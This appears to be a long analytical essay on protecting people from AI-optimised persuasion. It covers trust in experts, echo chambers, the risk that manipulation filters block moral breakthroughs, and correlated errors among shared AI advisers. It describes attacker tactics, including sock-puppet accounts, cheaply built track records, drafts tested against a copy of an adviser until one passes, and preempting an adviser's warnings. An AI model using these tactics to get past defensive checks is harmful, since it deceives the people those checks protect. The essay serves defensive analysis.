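| Interests and biases | In one review, 5% of company-funded studies of cancer drugs reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 38% of nonprofit-funded ones | A whole field can share a bias |
| Track record | The expert has often been right about things that outsiders could later check | The novice often can't find the record |

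Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these. Hardly anyone today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the city that day will be able to see whether it happens. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, people who know no astronomy can infer that she knows something they don't.

He also shows that a second expert who has heard the first adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Suppose the teacher starts at even odds, and each expert is four times as likely to endorse a claim if it is true. One endorsement takes her to 80%, and two independent ones take her to 94%. Ten independent endorsements would leave about one chance in a million that the claim is false. If nine of the ten only repeat the first, she should still be at 80%. An attacker who can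 run ten accounts on the same AI model benefits if she treats their endorsements as independent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady rejects the general principle that agreement counts as evidence only if it is independent. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen illustrates the objection in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* with scientists who accept climate change. Most of them have not analyzed the data and are trusting climate specialists. Their agreement still counts as evidence because they have good reasons to trust those specialists.

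### How trust turns against outsiders

Relying on sources makes people vulnerable to anyone who can change which sources they trust. Nguyen distinguishes an *epistemic bubble*, which leaves other voices out, from an *echo chamber*, which discredits them. Members of an echo chamber trust insiders far more than outsiders, and their shared beliefs include reasons for doing so. Hearing the other side may change the mind of someone in a bubble, but someone in an echo chamber may have heard it many times already and have an explanation for it.

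The leaders can even use disagreement to increase members' trust. In one of Nguyen's examples, a cult leader teaches that ghosts from Mars control everyone outside the group, and that these people will deny it and call the group a cult. When outsiders do, members trust the leader more because he predicted it. The philosopher Endre Begby calls this tactic *evidential preemption*. The correct prediction isn't evidence for the story, because outsiders would deny the story at least as readily if it were false.

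Nguyen describes a 2016 case in which members of an online forum believed that a pizza restaurant in Washington was the center of a child trafficking ring. One of them went there with a rifle to investigate, found no captive children and surrendered to the police. The other members decided that he was a paid actor and took his report as further proof of the conspiracy.

A persuader could use the same trick against a defensive AI. The Far Horizon Trust could predict in its letter that the teacher's adviser will call the letter manipulative, and say this is because the company that built the adviser cares only about people alive today. If the adviser then gives an accurate warning, the trust appears to have been right about the adviser. The adviser could tell the teacher about the trick beforehand, but it would then be preempting the trust's claims in the same way.

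She can't settle the matter just by looking for distrust, because distrust is sometimes justified. Nguyen points out that an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany would have been right to think that most people around him were corrupt and would try to undermine his true beliefs. *Am I in an echo chamber?* similarly points out that healthy communities of experts, such as medical researchers, systematically distrust and dismiss some outsiders. The teacher has to find out whether the reasons for distrust are true, which means checking some content.

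### When both sides have AI

A good track record is reassuring partly because it is hard to acquire, but AI makes some records cheap to build. An AI account could spend three years giving the teacher correct answers about taxes and gardening, then use the teacher's trust to recommend one bequest. A reputation prevents betrayal only if keeping it is worth more than what its owner could gain by betraying someone. It isn't worth more if the account costs $10 a year to run and the teacher's house is at stake. A tool that tracks reliability would still give the account an excellent score when it recommended the bequest.

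An attacker could also get a good record by luck. If it ran 1,024 accounts and had them give every possible set of answers to ten yes-or-no questions about the future, one account would be right every time. The attacker could delete the others and present the remaining one to the teacher as an oracle. Goldman partly answers this problem in his discussion of track records, where he points out that many questions put to experts have a huge number of possible answers, such as which of tens of thousands of medicines will help a patient, so nobody is likely to get them right by guessing. The teacher's adviser should give correct answers to such questions much more weight than correct yes-or-no predictions, and should ask how many other accounts the same operator has closed.

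Friends with honest records can also mislead a reader. If her oldest friend sincerely accepts an argument that was optimized to persuade and repeats it to her, his sincerity doesn't change how the argument was selected. If he is about as easy to convince as she is, his agreement adds little evidence, because he would probably have agreed whether or not the argument was sound. It adds more if he looked for objections and checked them before accepting the argument.

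*LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), a LessWrong essay by TsviBT, argues that a text doesn't tell the reader everything that matters about the thinking behind it. In TsviBT's view, people need to be able to ask follow-up questions of whoever makes a claim, and that person's reputation should suffer if the claim turns out to be wrong. People who publish AI-written text as their own weaken both checks, because they may not understand the claims or be able to defend them. TsviBT also wants people to trace claims back to whoever first made them. If Bob says that Alice cheats and Carol says that Alice lies, but both of them heard it from Eve, there is only one accuser. The teacher could ask her friend where he heard the argument, and her adviser could compare his answer with the letters other people have received.

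AI has the opposite effect on arguments that a machine can check completely. A small program can verify every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, no matter who wrote it. Suppose an AI would find a proof of a true statement half the time, and a faulty proof of a false statement would get past the checker one time in a million. A proof that passes should then raise the teacher's 20% to more than 99.99%. The sender's skill no longer weakens the evidence, because the checker rarely accepts a faulty proof, however many attempts the sender makes. But the program only verifies that the conclusion follows from the premises. A formal proof that she should leave her house to the trust would need a moral premise, and she would still have to decide whether to accept it.

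Most arguments fall in between, and an AI adviser could help her follow more of them. It could explain the statistics in a study or rerun a calculation, which would bring her closer to Yudkowsky's listener who understands the whole case. She would then be relying on the adviser as Hardwig's layperson relies on one expert to assess another, so she would need reasons to trust the adviser.

In a discussion with Christiano about detecting manipulation, Dai suggested that a defender could predict what a speaker would naturally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had influenced them. Christiano preferred to look directly at what a message would do to its reader rather than estimate whether the speaker is malicious or compromised. His approach has a clear advantage when the speaker is the teacher's honest friend, or an account that has behaved perfectly for three years. But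 a predicted effect can't replace the likelihood ratio. If the adviser predicts that the letter would convince 95% of readers like her, she still needs to know how often equally skilled letters would convince them of something false.

Christiano also considers the source. He expected filtering to provide a minority of the protection, and much of the rest to come from deposits, legal liability and learning which people are good to talk to.

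### Which questions suit which policy

In a related paper, *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen sorts fields by whether outsiders can recognize success. People who know nothing about aeronautical engineering can see that planes rarely crash, so they have a reason to trust the field and the credentials it awards. Outsiders can't judge particle physics directly, but engineers use its results to build nuclear reactors that work. Nguyen calls a field a *cognitive island* if it has neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to another field that has one. Only experts in such a field can recognize its other experts. He thinks the most likely examples are morality, aesthetics, and perhaps philosophy.

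One letter can contain several kinds of claims. The teacher's adviser can check the Far Horizon Trust's figure of 100 against the study it came from, no matter who sent the letter. Suppose the trust also promises that its seed vault will work for 200 years. She can't evaluate the design, so she should ask engineers who don't work for the trust and whose earlier vaults have lasted. For claims like this, a record of success on questions that were hard to guess deserves much more weight than a polished explanation.

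When the trust says that people in the distant future matter as much as her nieces, neither method works well, because she can't look up the answer or independently check which moral philosophers have been right in the past. Alexander's policy is safest here in the short run, so she should give little weight to how convinced she feels just after reading. She can still look in the letter for considerations she hadn't thought of, and see which survive criticism from people who formed their views independently of the trust and of one another. She might also give more weight to an essay published 40 years ago, because its author could not have tested drafts on a simulation of her. This protects her only partly, since the trust could search 100,000 old essays for the one most likely to persuade her.

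Nguyen thinks people can use moral experts to improve a fairly good moral sense, but can't count on them to correct a bad one. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for moral advice will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse, and his new beliefs will then guide his next choice of adviser. Judging arguments by their content would not reliably help him, because he would use the same moral sense to judge them. If he followed Alexander's policy, he would also ignore the argument that could change his mind.

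## Would a filter against manipulation also block important new ideas?

Under Alexander's policy, each reader decides which arguments to discount. A filter would screen arguments before she read them, and it would have to rely on features that important new ideas share with manipulation.

A transformative moral idea is unexpected, since otherwise people would probably hold it already, and it conflicts with their present values. If it catches on, it spreads quickly and changes what they do. A filter for mass manipulation would look for the same four signs. The British campaign against the slave trade, in the late 1780s and early 1790s, had all of them. Its organizers sent the same material to towns across the country, including a diagram of hundreds of people packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. Thomas Clarkson, one of the organizers, estimated that 300,000 people gave up sugar grown by slaves.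 A filter built on the values of the time could have correctly classed this as a coordinated emotional campaign.

A filter has to act on a campaign for a sound new idea before anyone has most of the evidence that separates it from manipulation. Over time, a sound idea tends to survive criticism, and people still endorse their change of mind after learning how it happened.

### Dai's argument about moral progress

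Dai raised this problem in his exchange with Christiano. People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones, so a filter that flags whatever a speaker would not naturally say would have to predict the good changes to avoid flagging them.

Suppose the retired teacher concludes, after months of thought, that she has been badly wrong about how people should treat animals. Her oldest friend's filter didn't predict this change. Before she writes to him about it, her own adviser warns that the message will make his filter more likely to block her, now or later, and asks whether she still wants to send it. Dai concluded that moral progress would then depend more on what filters predict than on what people think.

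The warnings could do more damage than the blocking. Suppose 20 people reach an important new view, but half of them keep quiet after such a warning. If the other ten each send a message and filters block 40% of those, only six get through. The filters' records would include the four blocked messages but omit the ten that were never sent.

Dai also argued that a bad filter could keep people from fixing it. To improve the filter's model of healthy moral change, people would have to discuss what the model gets wrong. But an attacker would also propose changes to the model, so neither side of the discussion could tell whether the other was trying to fix the filter or get past it, and the error could become permanent.

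Christiano agreed that when people work out hard moral questions together, his proposal to judge messages by their effects would look a lot like the filter Dai described. He also accepted that a protected civilization might fail to develop the way it wants, and might have to decide which changes in its values count as undesirable drift.

A more cautious filter could ignore one person's surprising change of mind and react only when many people shift in the same direction after contact with the same source. That would let through the teacher's letter to her friend, but it would still catch a new moral idea once it began to persuade many people.

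### Eight good arguments among 654

Suppose 10,000 new moral arguments circulate in a year, and a filter flags them at the rates below. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of argument | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformative and sound | 20 | 40% | 8 | 12 |
| Engineered to manipulate | 480 | 95% | 456 | 24 |
| Ordinary | 9,500 | 2% | 190 | 9,310 |
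| Total | 10,000 | | 654 | 9,346 |

By the usual measures, this filter is excellent. It removes 95% of the manipulation and flags only about 2% of honest arguments, but it also blocks 40% of the breakthroughs. A reviewer would find one breakthrough in every 82 flagged arguments. After reading several dozen manipulative ones, she would have good reason to expect the next to be manipulative too.

Breakthroughs are still more common among the flagged arguments than among those that pass, where only one in 779 is a breakthrough. The filter flags unusual arguments of every kind, so discarding the flagged arguments unread would throw away the group with the highest share of breakthroughs.

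The filter blocks 57 manipulative arguments for every breakthrough it blocks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It would be a very good trade if the manipulative arguments were scams, but a terrible one if the lost breakthrough were the case against slavery.

### What human gatekeepers miss

Scientific journals and funders have long made similar decisions, and researchers can track what happened to rejected work. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero reported in 2015 on 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals. The journals published 62, and 757 others eventually appeared elsewhere. Papers that reviewers liked better generally received more citations. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, and they had turned down 12 of the top 15 without sending them to reviewers.

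The journals rejected nearly everything, so missing all 14 is less damning than it looks. If they had picked their 62 papers at random from the 819 that were eventually published somewhere, they would still have had about a one-in-three chance of missing all 14. The study gives little reason to think that the journals were biased against exceptional papers, though it does suggest that they were bad at spotting them.

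*The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* reports more favorable results. Papers in the most-cited tenth of their journal were only 23% as likely as the rest to have previously been rejected without review, and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review.

Citations measure success, and many successful papers are conventional. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) measured the novelty of research proposals directly, by counting how many of each proposal's pairs of topic keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. They had 142 scientists at an American medical school each score 15 randomly assigned proposals. Scores rose with novelty at first, then fell for the most novel fifth. After adjustments for topic, the author's record and other features, the estimated gap between the least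 and most novel proposals was about 2.7 points on a 10-point scale. Without adjustments it was 0.25 points, which could be chance. Boudreau and colleagues also couldn't rule out that highly novel proposals really are worse on average.

New ideas may be worse on average than conventional ones and still include more of the best work. *Bias against Novelty in Science* (Wang, Veugelers and Stephan, 2017) scored more than 660,000 papers from 2001 on whether they cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Over 15 years, highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than papers with no new combinations of being in the most-cited 1% of their field. They also had 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth instead of the middle. A gatekeeper who mainly wants to avoid bad papers therefore has a reason to reject novel ones. Developers who hear complaints only about the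 manipulation their filter missed would likewise have a reason to let it block new ideas.

The highly novel papers were also slow to gain recognition. In the first two years, they were less likely than conventional ones to be among the most cited, and they gained an advantage only in the fourth year. That advantage came from citations in other fields. Within their own field, they had no clear advantage even after 15 years.

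### Do AI reviewers penalize new ideas?

Researchers have tested AI systems mainly as reviewers of scientific work. These tests give some idea of how models score unfamiliar arguments, though reviewing is a different task from detecting manipulation.

*Pre-review to Peer review* (Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi, 2025) compared the scores that nine openly available models gave papers with what later happened to those papers. The correlations between scores and novelty were all weak, and the models did not penalize novelty uniformly. Models and humans both tended to give lower scores to disruptive papers, meaning those that later researchers build on in place of earlier work. The strongest correlation for a model was −0.21, compared with −0.09 for humans. But most models slightly favored papers that combined ideas in unusual ways, while humans slightly disfavored them.

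Much seems to depend on how developers build the reviewer. *PRISM* (2026) reports that one AI reviewer judged the work novel in 83% of its claims about novelty, another in 41%, and human reviewers in 62%. Developers may therefore be able to adjust a filter's bias if they can measure it.

Newer models may still have trouble picking out the best work. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review 300 papers submitted to a leading AI conference. All three models gave accepted papers higher scores than rejected ones. But none scored papers chosen for talks, the conference's top category, significantly differently from those accepted only as posters. Human reviewers did, giving the talks a median score of 6.5 and the posters 5.33. The comparison favors the humans, because the conference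 used their ratings in its decisions.

An AI filter might also favor an attacker who writes with AI. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), AI reviewers scored AI-written research proposals about one point higher out of five than proposals by human experts, while human reviewers scored both about the same. The study covered only eight research projects. If the pattern carries over to moral arguments, a clumsy letter from a person with a new idea would look worse to the filter beside a polished one from the Far Horizon Trust.

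Writers also adapt to gatekeepers, which bears on Dai's worry about self-censorship. Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026) describes a Northwestern University analysis of 5,700 grant proposals and 131,000 awards from two US science agencies. At both agencies, heavier use of AI in writing was associated with less distinctive ideas. At one of them, the National Institutes of Health, it was also associated with a better chance of funding, according to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants, study finds* (2026). As far as the researchers know, the reviewers were human. The study can't show that AI caused either difference, but the results are consistent with applicants drifting toward what reviewers approve.

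*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models how such a drift could become permanent. Scientists choose between exploring and producing work designed for acceptance, and reviewers choose between reading carefully and relying on quick signals of quality. When most reviewers read carefully, exploration is rewarded, and the number of submissions stays low enough for careful reading. When most reviewers rely on quick signals, exploration brings little reward, and there are so many safe submissions that reading them carefully takes too much effort. Under some conditions both situations are stable, because nobody gains by changing alone. A temporary program that rewards careful reading can then have a lasting effect if it is large enough to move the community from the second situation to the first. The model uses illustrative numbers and doesn't predict what will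 happen in any real field.

### Mill's objection to silencing

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that "all silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility". In his view, censors assume infallibility when they settle a question for other people without letting them hear the other side, even if the censors don't feel certain themselves.

Mill considered the objection that governments already act on uncertain beliefs when they levy taxes or fight wars, so they may also suppress opinions they think harmful. He answered that people are entitled to rely on a belief because anyone has been free to refute it and nobody has succeeded. Suppressing refutations removes the grounds for relying on the belief. A society that had filtered out every strong argument for animals' interests could not cite the lack of such arguments as evidence that it treated animals acceptably.

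The filter's designers could reply that they aren't suppressing any opinion. They block a message because somebody engineered it to manipulate people, and anyone may still argue honestly for the same conclusion. Mill's argument has much less force against such a filter. Mill himself thought the setting of a remark could matter. He would let a newspaper say that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow punishment for saying so to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

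This reply works only if the filter responds to a message's origins, such as a forged sender or a hidden sponsor. It fails if the filter treats conflict with present values as a warning sign, because the filter is then responding to the message's conclusion. Even signs of coordination are ambiguous, as the abolitionists' mailings show.

### Second chances for flagged arguments

The mildest remedy is to attach a warning to flagged arguments and let people read them. Warnings still do some harm, as the warden's effect on honest conversations shows. If a warning halves the influence of every flagged argument in the example, the loss falls from eight breakthroughs to the equivalent of four, and the protection falls from 456 manipulative arguments to the equivalent of 228. The ratio of manipulative arguments stopped to breakthroughs lost is still 57 to one, and it improves only if the warning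 helps readers tell the two kinds apart. But readers can see what the filter flagged and complain when it is wrong, which makes a bad filter easier to fix.

A community could also admit a random tenth of the flagged arguments. In an average year, that would let in about 46 manipulative arguments and 0.8 breakthroughs, again 57 to one. The main use of this sample is to measure the filter's mistakes, which is impossible if nobody reads the flagged arguments. It would take more than 12 years to admit ten breakthroughs and, if moral ideas resemble novel papers, several more years for people to recognize the last of them. That is too slow for a company improving a product but might be acceptable to people who expect to deliberate for centuries.

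Appeal panels can do better than chance if their members can tell good arguments from manipulative ones. The Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has piloted a simpler human check for research grants, in which an algorithm screens proposals before peer review and suggests to a human overseer which immature ones to remove. Suppose three people review each flagged moral argument, and any one of them can release it. If each would approve half of the breakthroughs and a tenth of the manipulative arguments, the panel releases seven of the eight breakthroughs and about 124 of the 456 manipulative arguments, or about 18 manipulative arguments for each breakthrough. If release takes two votes out of three, the panel releases four breakthroughs and about 13 manipulative arguments.

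These figures assume that reviewers make independent mistakes. Boudreau and colleagues warn that combining more opinions helps little when evaluators misjudge unfamiliar ideas in the same way. A panel drawn from several moral traditions might help, since the novel papers that Wang and colleagues studied owed their success to readers in other fields. Panels also need reasons they can examine. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate* notes that editors of one journal agreed only modestly when screening the same submissions, because they were applying vague criteria such as novelty and likely interest.

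Delay gives critics time to find errors, and it removes the advantage of messages written for a moment of grief or panic. But withholding an argument from everyone for four years wouldn't reproduce the slow recognition that Wang and colleagues found, because anyone could read those papers from the start. The delay has to apply to wide circulation or to action, while some people can still read the argument and try to answer it.

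If a filter blocks an important idea, the last hope is that somebody else will think of it. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection independently, and an argument that people reach independently is less likely to be one attacker's product. If a blocked argument has a 5% chance of being rediscovered each year, it has a 40% chance within ten years and a 92% chance within fifty. Mill thought rediscovery was truth's only real advantage over persecution, but he also pointed out that authorities had put down the Reformation at least twenty times before Luther. A filter that blocked the argument the first time would probably block it again, especially if everyone used the same one. The delay also harms people whom the argument would have helped, such as slaves.

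### Ideas also get lost without a filter

Removing the filter wouldn't guarantee that anyone reads the eight blocked breakthroughs, because people can read only a little of what others write. Suppose the teacher reads 20 of the 10,000 arguments each month, chosen at random. Without a filter, she comes across a breakthrough about once every 25 months. The filter lengthens that wait to about 39 months.

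Suppose that cheap AI raises the number of manipulative arguments from 480 to 90,000 and nothing else changes. Without a filter, she finds a breakthrough about once every 21 years. With the filter, she finds one about every five years, even though it still blocks 40% of breakthroughs. At these error rates, the filter starts to help her find breakthroughs when about 41% of all arguments are manipulative. It protects her from manipulation at any level, so it could be worth having well below that share.

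Honest writing can also crowd out new ideas. Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, who study research funding, warn that reviewers may soon face so many good applications that they will have to make "largely arbitrary choices", according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’*. They add that nobody can yet say exactly how much of the increase is due to AI. A filter against manipulation would not reduce this crowding, because it would let honest applications through and reviewers would still have more than they could read.

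## What happens when a whole population relies on the same defensive AI?

A *correlated failure* happens when many people go wrong at once because they depend on the same system, or on systems with the same flaws. For example, if one reader's filter wrongly blocks an argument, her friends may still see it and tell her about it, but not if they all use the same filter. A shared adviser that blocks nothing can still cause a correlated failure by giving everyone the same bad advice.

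Suppose 1,000 people have to decide whether an argument is sound, and each follows an AI adviser that is wrong 10% of the time. If they have 1,000 separate advisers that err independently, about 100 people will be wrong on any given question, and the number will rarely fall outside the range from 70 to 130. A wrong majority is practically impossible. If they all share one adviser, everyone is right on nine questions out of ten and everyone is wrong on the tenth. With three independent advisers, each serving a third of the people, the majority is wrong whenever at least two of the three err:

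3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

That is 2.8% of the time. With five advisers it is about 0.9%.

On average, 100 of the 1,000 people are wrong regardless of how many share an adviser, so someone choosing an adviser for herself has no reason to care how many others use it. The number does matter to the group if it decides by majority or if its members correct one another. If 100 people are wrong, they can learn from the other 900, but if all 1,000 are wrong, they may take their agreement as proof that they are right.

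The case with 1,000 advisers illustrates a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters on a yes-or-no question are each more likely to be right than wrong, and err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) explains that independence requires voters to act without influence from one another or from any external factor. A shared adviser is an external factor, so it violates this assumption.

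Condorcet's result reverses if voters are more likely to be wrong than right. If each adviser were wrong 60% of the time, a large group following independent advisers would almost always reach the wrong answer, while a group with one shared adviser would be right 40% of the time. Independence therefore helps only on questions where the advisers do better than chance, and advisers in Aristotle's Athens might not have done so on whether slavery was wrong.

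### Do different models make different mistakes?

Several companies offer capable models, so people could choose different ones. But this helps much less if the models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

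Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend using a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models. They also had nine models grade other models' answers, and the graders gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after adjusting for accuracy. If this carries over to persuasion, an adviser might be too lenient toward a persuader similar to itself.

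One way to express the overlap is to ask how many independent judges a panel is worth. If *n* judges have an average error correlation of *ρ*, the answer is approximately

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested how well nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. "Wrong" here means disagreeing with the majority of 100 human annotators, who may have been mistaken on the harder items.

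Newer models are more accurate but seem no more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers about 92% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. A majority vote reduced the error rate only from about 8% to 6.7%, compared with 1.8% if the judges had been independent.

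A correlation of 0.56 would arise if the advisers all copied one source on 56% of questions and erred independently on the rest. Applied to the 1,000 people, this simple model gives the following results:

| Advisers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, correlation of 0.56 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One for everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Three | 2.8% | 6.8% |
| Five | 0.9% | 6.0% |
| One for each person | Almost never | 5.6% |

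Most of the benefit of having several advisers disappears, and adding more than three hardly helps.

Different advisers may also think of many of the same arguments. An adviser could help the retired teacher with a one-sided letter by supplying the missing considerations, but if every adviser supplies the same ones, everyone will overlook the rest. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and compared the answers using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning. Answers from different models were 71% to 82% similar on average, and many of the metaphors compared time to a river.

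The evidence for this "hivemind" is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, point out that answers to the same request resemble each other even when they express different ideas. Such pairs are typically 70% to 72% similar by the same measure. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for this, and in their own test of 15 newer models, 80% of the answers still included the river. But people have described time as a river since antiquity, and nobody has compared the models' answers with those of people given the same requests.

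Evidence on whether different models make the same errors is mixed. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested had very similar error patterns across 62 tasks, but that Claude's and Gemini's were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12. In Kohli's experiment, however, a Claude model and a Gemini model had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60. Two AI advisers may therefore make unrelated errors on one kind of question and similar errors on another.

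### When a more accurate adviser makes the group worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that sharing an adviser can lower the quality of a group's decisions, even if the adviser is better than what people would otherwise use. This can happen even when nothing unusual occurs and nobody attacks the system.

"Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare" models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a ranking whose mistakes have already affected the first choice, when a fresh evaluation would often have found someone better. A firm that adopts the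 algorithm also leaves fewer good candidates for the other firm, because it overlooks fewer of them. Under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy at which each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither used it.

The loss may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three candidates, sharing an algorithm lowered the firms' total gain from hiring by about 4%. They also describe a standard ranking model in which sharing makes no difference, and cases in which it helps. When Kim and colleagues simulated a job market with real résumés, firms were least reliable at hiring the best applicants if they all used the same model. Firms did best with the latest models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their accuracy more than made up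 for it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in the hiring market it models.

Unlike employers competing for a job candidate, two people can adopt the same belief. The result is therefore most relevant when a community benefits from its members making different choices, such as which new arguments to investigate. Suppose two researchers each have time to examine one argument, and only one of the available arguments is important. A shared adviser picks it 60% of the time, while each researcher alone would pick it 50% of the time. Each researcher does better by following the adviser, but together they find the argument 60% of the time if they both follow it and 75% of the time if they judge independently.

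### One weakness, many victims

So far the advisers' errors have occurred by chance, but an attacker looks for them. If an adviser misses 10% of manipulative letters, a sender who can test drafts on a copy of it needs to try about ten to find one that passes. If all 1,000 people use that adviser, the same letter gets past everyone's defenses.

The reward for finding a weakness also grows with the number of users. Suppose finding a reliable way to fool an adviser costs $1 million, and each exposed user is worth $1 to the attacker on average. An adviser with 100,000 users is not worth attacking, but one with 10 million users would return ten times the cost. Dividing those 10 million people among 100 advisers would make every attack unprofitable if each adviser had different weaknesses. If the same trick worked on half of the advisers, the attack would be profitable again. Farmers face a similar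 problem when they all plant one crop variety, because a single disease can destroy it everywhere. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that computer-security researchers have long used this comparison. An attacker who took over a shared adviser, instead of fooling it, would gain even more.

A few different advisers would not stop a determined attacker. An attacker would need about 1,000 drafts to get a single letter past three independent advisers, and the Far Horizon Trust wrote 4,000. If the advisers' errors were correlated as in the table, the attacker would need only about 18. An attacker who knew which adviser each person used could also write a separate letter for each group, which would take about 30 drafts in all.

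Using different advisers protects people better when they compare what their advisers tell them. A book or public speech reaches everyone in the same form, so if one of three advisers objects to it, people can ask why the other two did not. The teacher could get some of the same benefit for private letters by forwarding an important one to a friend who uses a different adviser.

### The case for sharing

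A shared defender has advantages. A community could spend its whole testing budget on one system, and a fix prompted by any user's report would protect everyone. If people relied on 100 different advisers instead, each developer would have to find and fix the same problem separately, and some would do so late or not at all. The weakest advisers might offer almost no protection, like the small model that never intervened in the social engineering tests.

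Suppose concentrated testing reduces a shared adviser's error rate from 10% to 4%. On average, 40 of the 1,000 people are then wrong instead of 100, and the majority is wrong 4% of the time. With three independent advisers that each err 10% of the time, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But three advisers as correlated as the models Hossain and colleagues tested would do worse than the improved shared adviser on both measures, with a wrong majority 6.8% of the time. The case for choosing the best model and improving it is therefore stronger when the available models are more alike.

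Several experiments support this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the best single model answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions but was often outvoted. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, likewise finds that combining models rarely beats using the best one on tasks with checkable answers.

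People can identify the best model on such tasks by checking its answers against a key. Because no key exists for questions like what the teacher owes to future generations, a community that chose one adviser for moral questions could not confirm it had chosen well. It would also be less likely to receive useful error reports, since people seldom notice that someone has shifted their values.

The right arrangement therefore depends on the threat. Scams harm people one at a time, and victims usually find out, so a single well-tested defender makes sense. A mistaken moral consensus could lead to a choice that nobody can reverse, so a 10% chance that everyone is wrong is much worse than a certainty that 10% of people are wrong. People could share one scam detector and still use different advisers to examine moral arguments.

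### Diversity that would help

Using AI advisers from different companies does not ensure that they make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested pairs drawn from 15 open models on true and false statements. Pairs from different model families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family, but both models accepted the same false statement about as often.

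Their formula explains why. If two advisers miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of manipulative letters, with an error correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two advisers each miss 10% of cases and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they both miss the same case 4.2% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26, about as much as changing model families did in one comparison, reduces this to 3.3%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving each adviser's miss rate reduces it to 2.0%. Diversifying advisers can therefore easily leave people less safe if it makes the advisers less accurate.

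Researchers do not know exactly why models err alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) suggests overlapping training text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as causes, but does not separate their effects. Goel and colleagues' preliminary results suggest that a different architecture alone may not help much. Training advisers on substantially different bodies of text, such as the writings of different moral traditions, would be more promising, as would having them built by organizations that do not copy one another's training methods. Nobody has shown that these steps would make advisers' errors about manipulation independent.

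Mixing strong and weak models makes a panel's judgments more independent. Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was more accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies on one set of questions, but less accurate on another because the small models made more errors of their own.

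Varying the methods of defense may do more to prevent shared failures than varying the models. A tool that traces citations and a rule that delays every change to a will for six months have little in common, so a manipulative letter that gets past one is no more likely to get past the other. Two models asked to spot manipulation in the same text are much more likely to miss the same thing.

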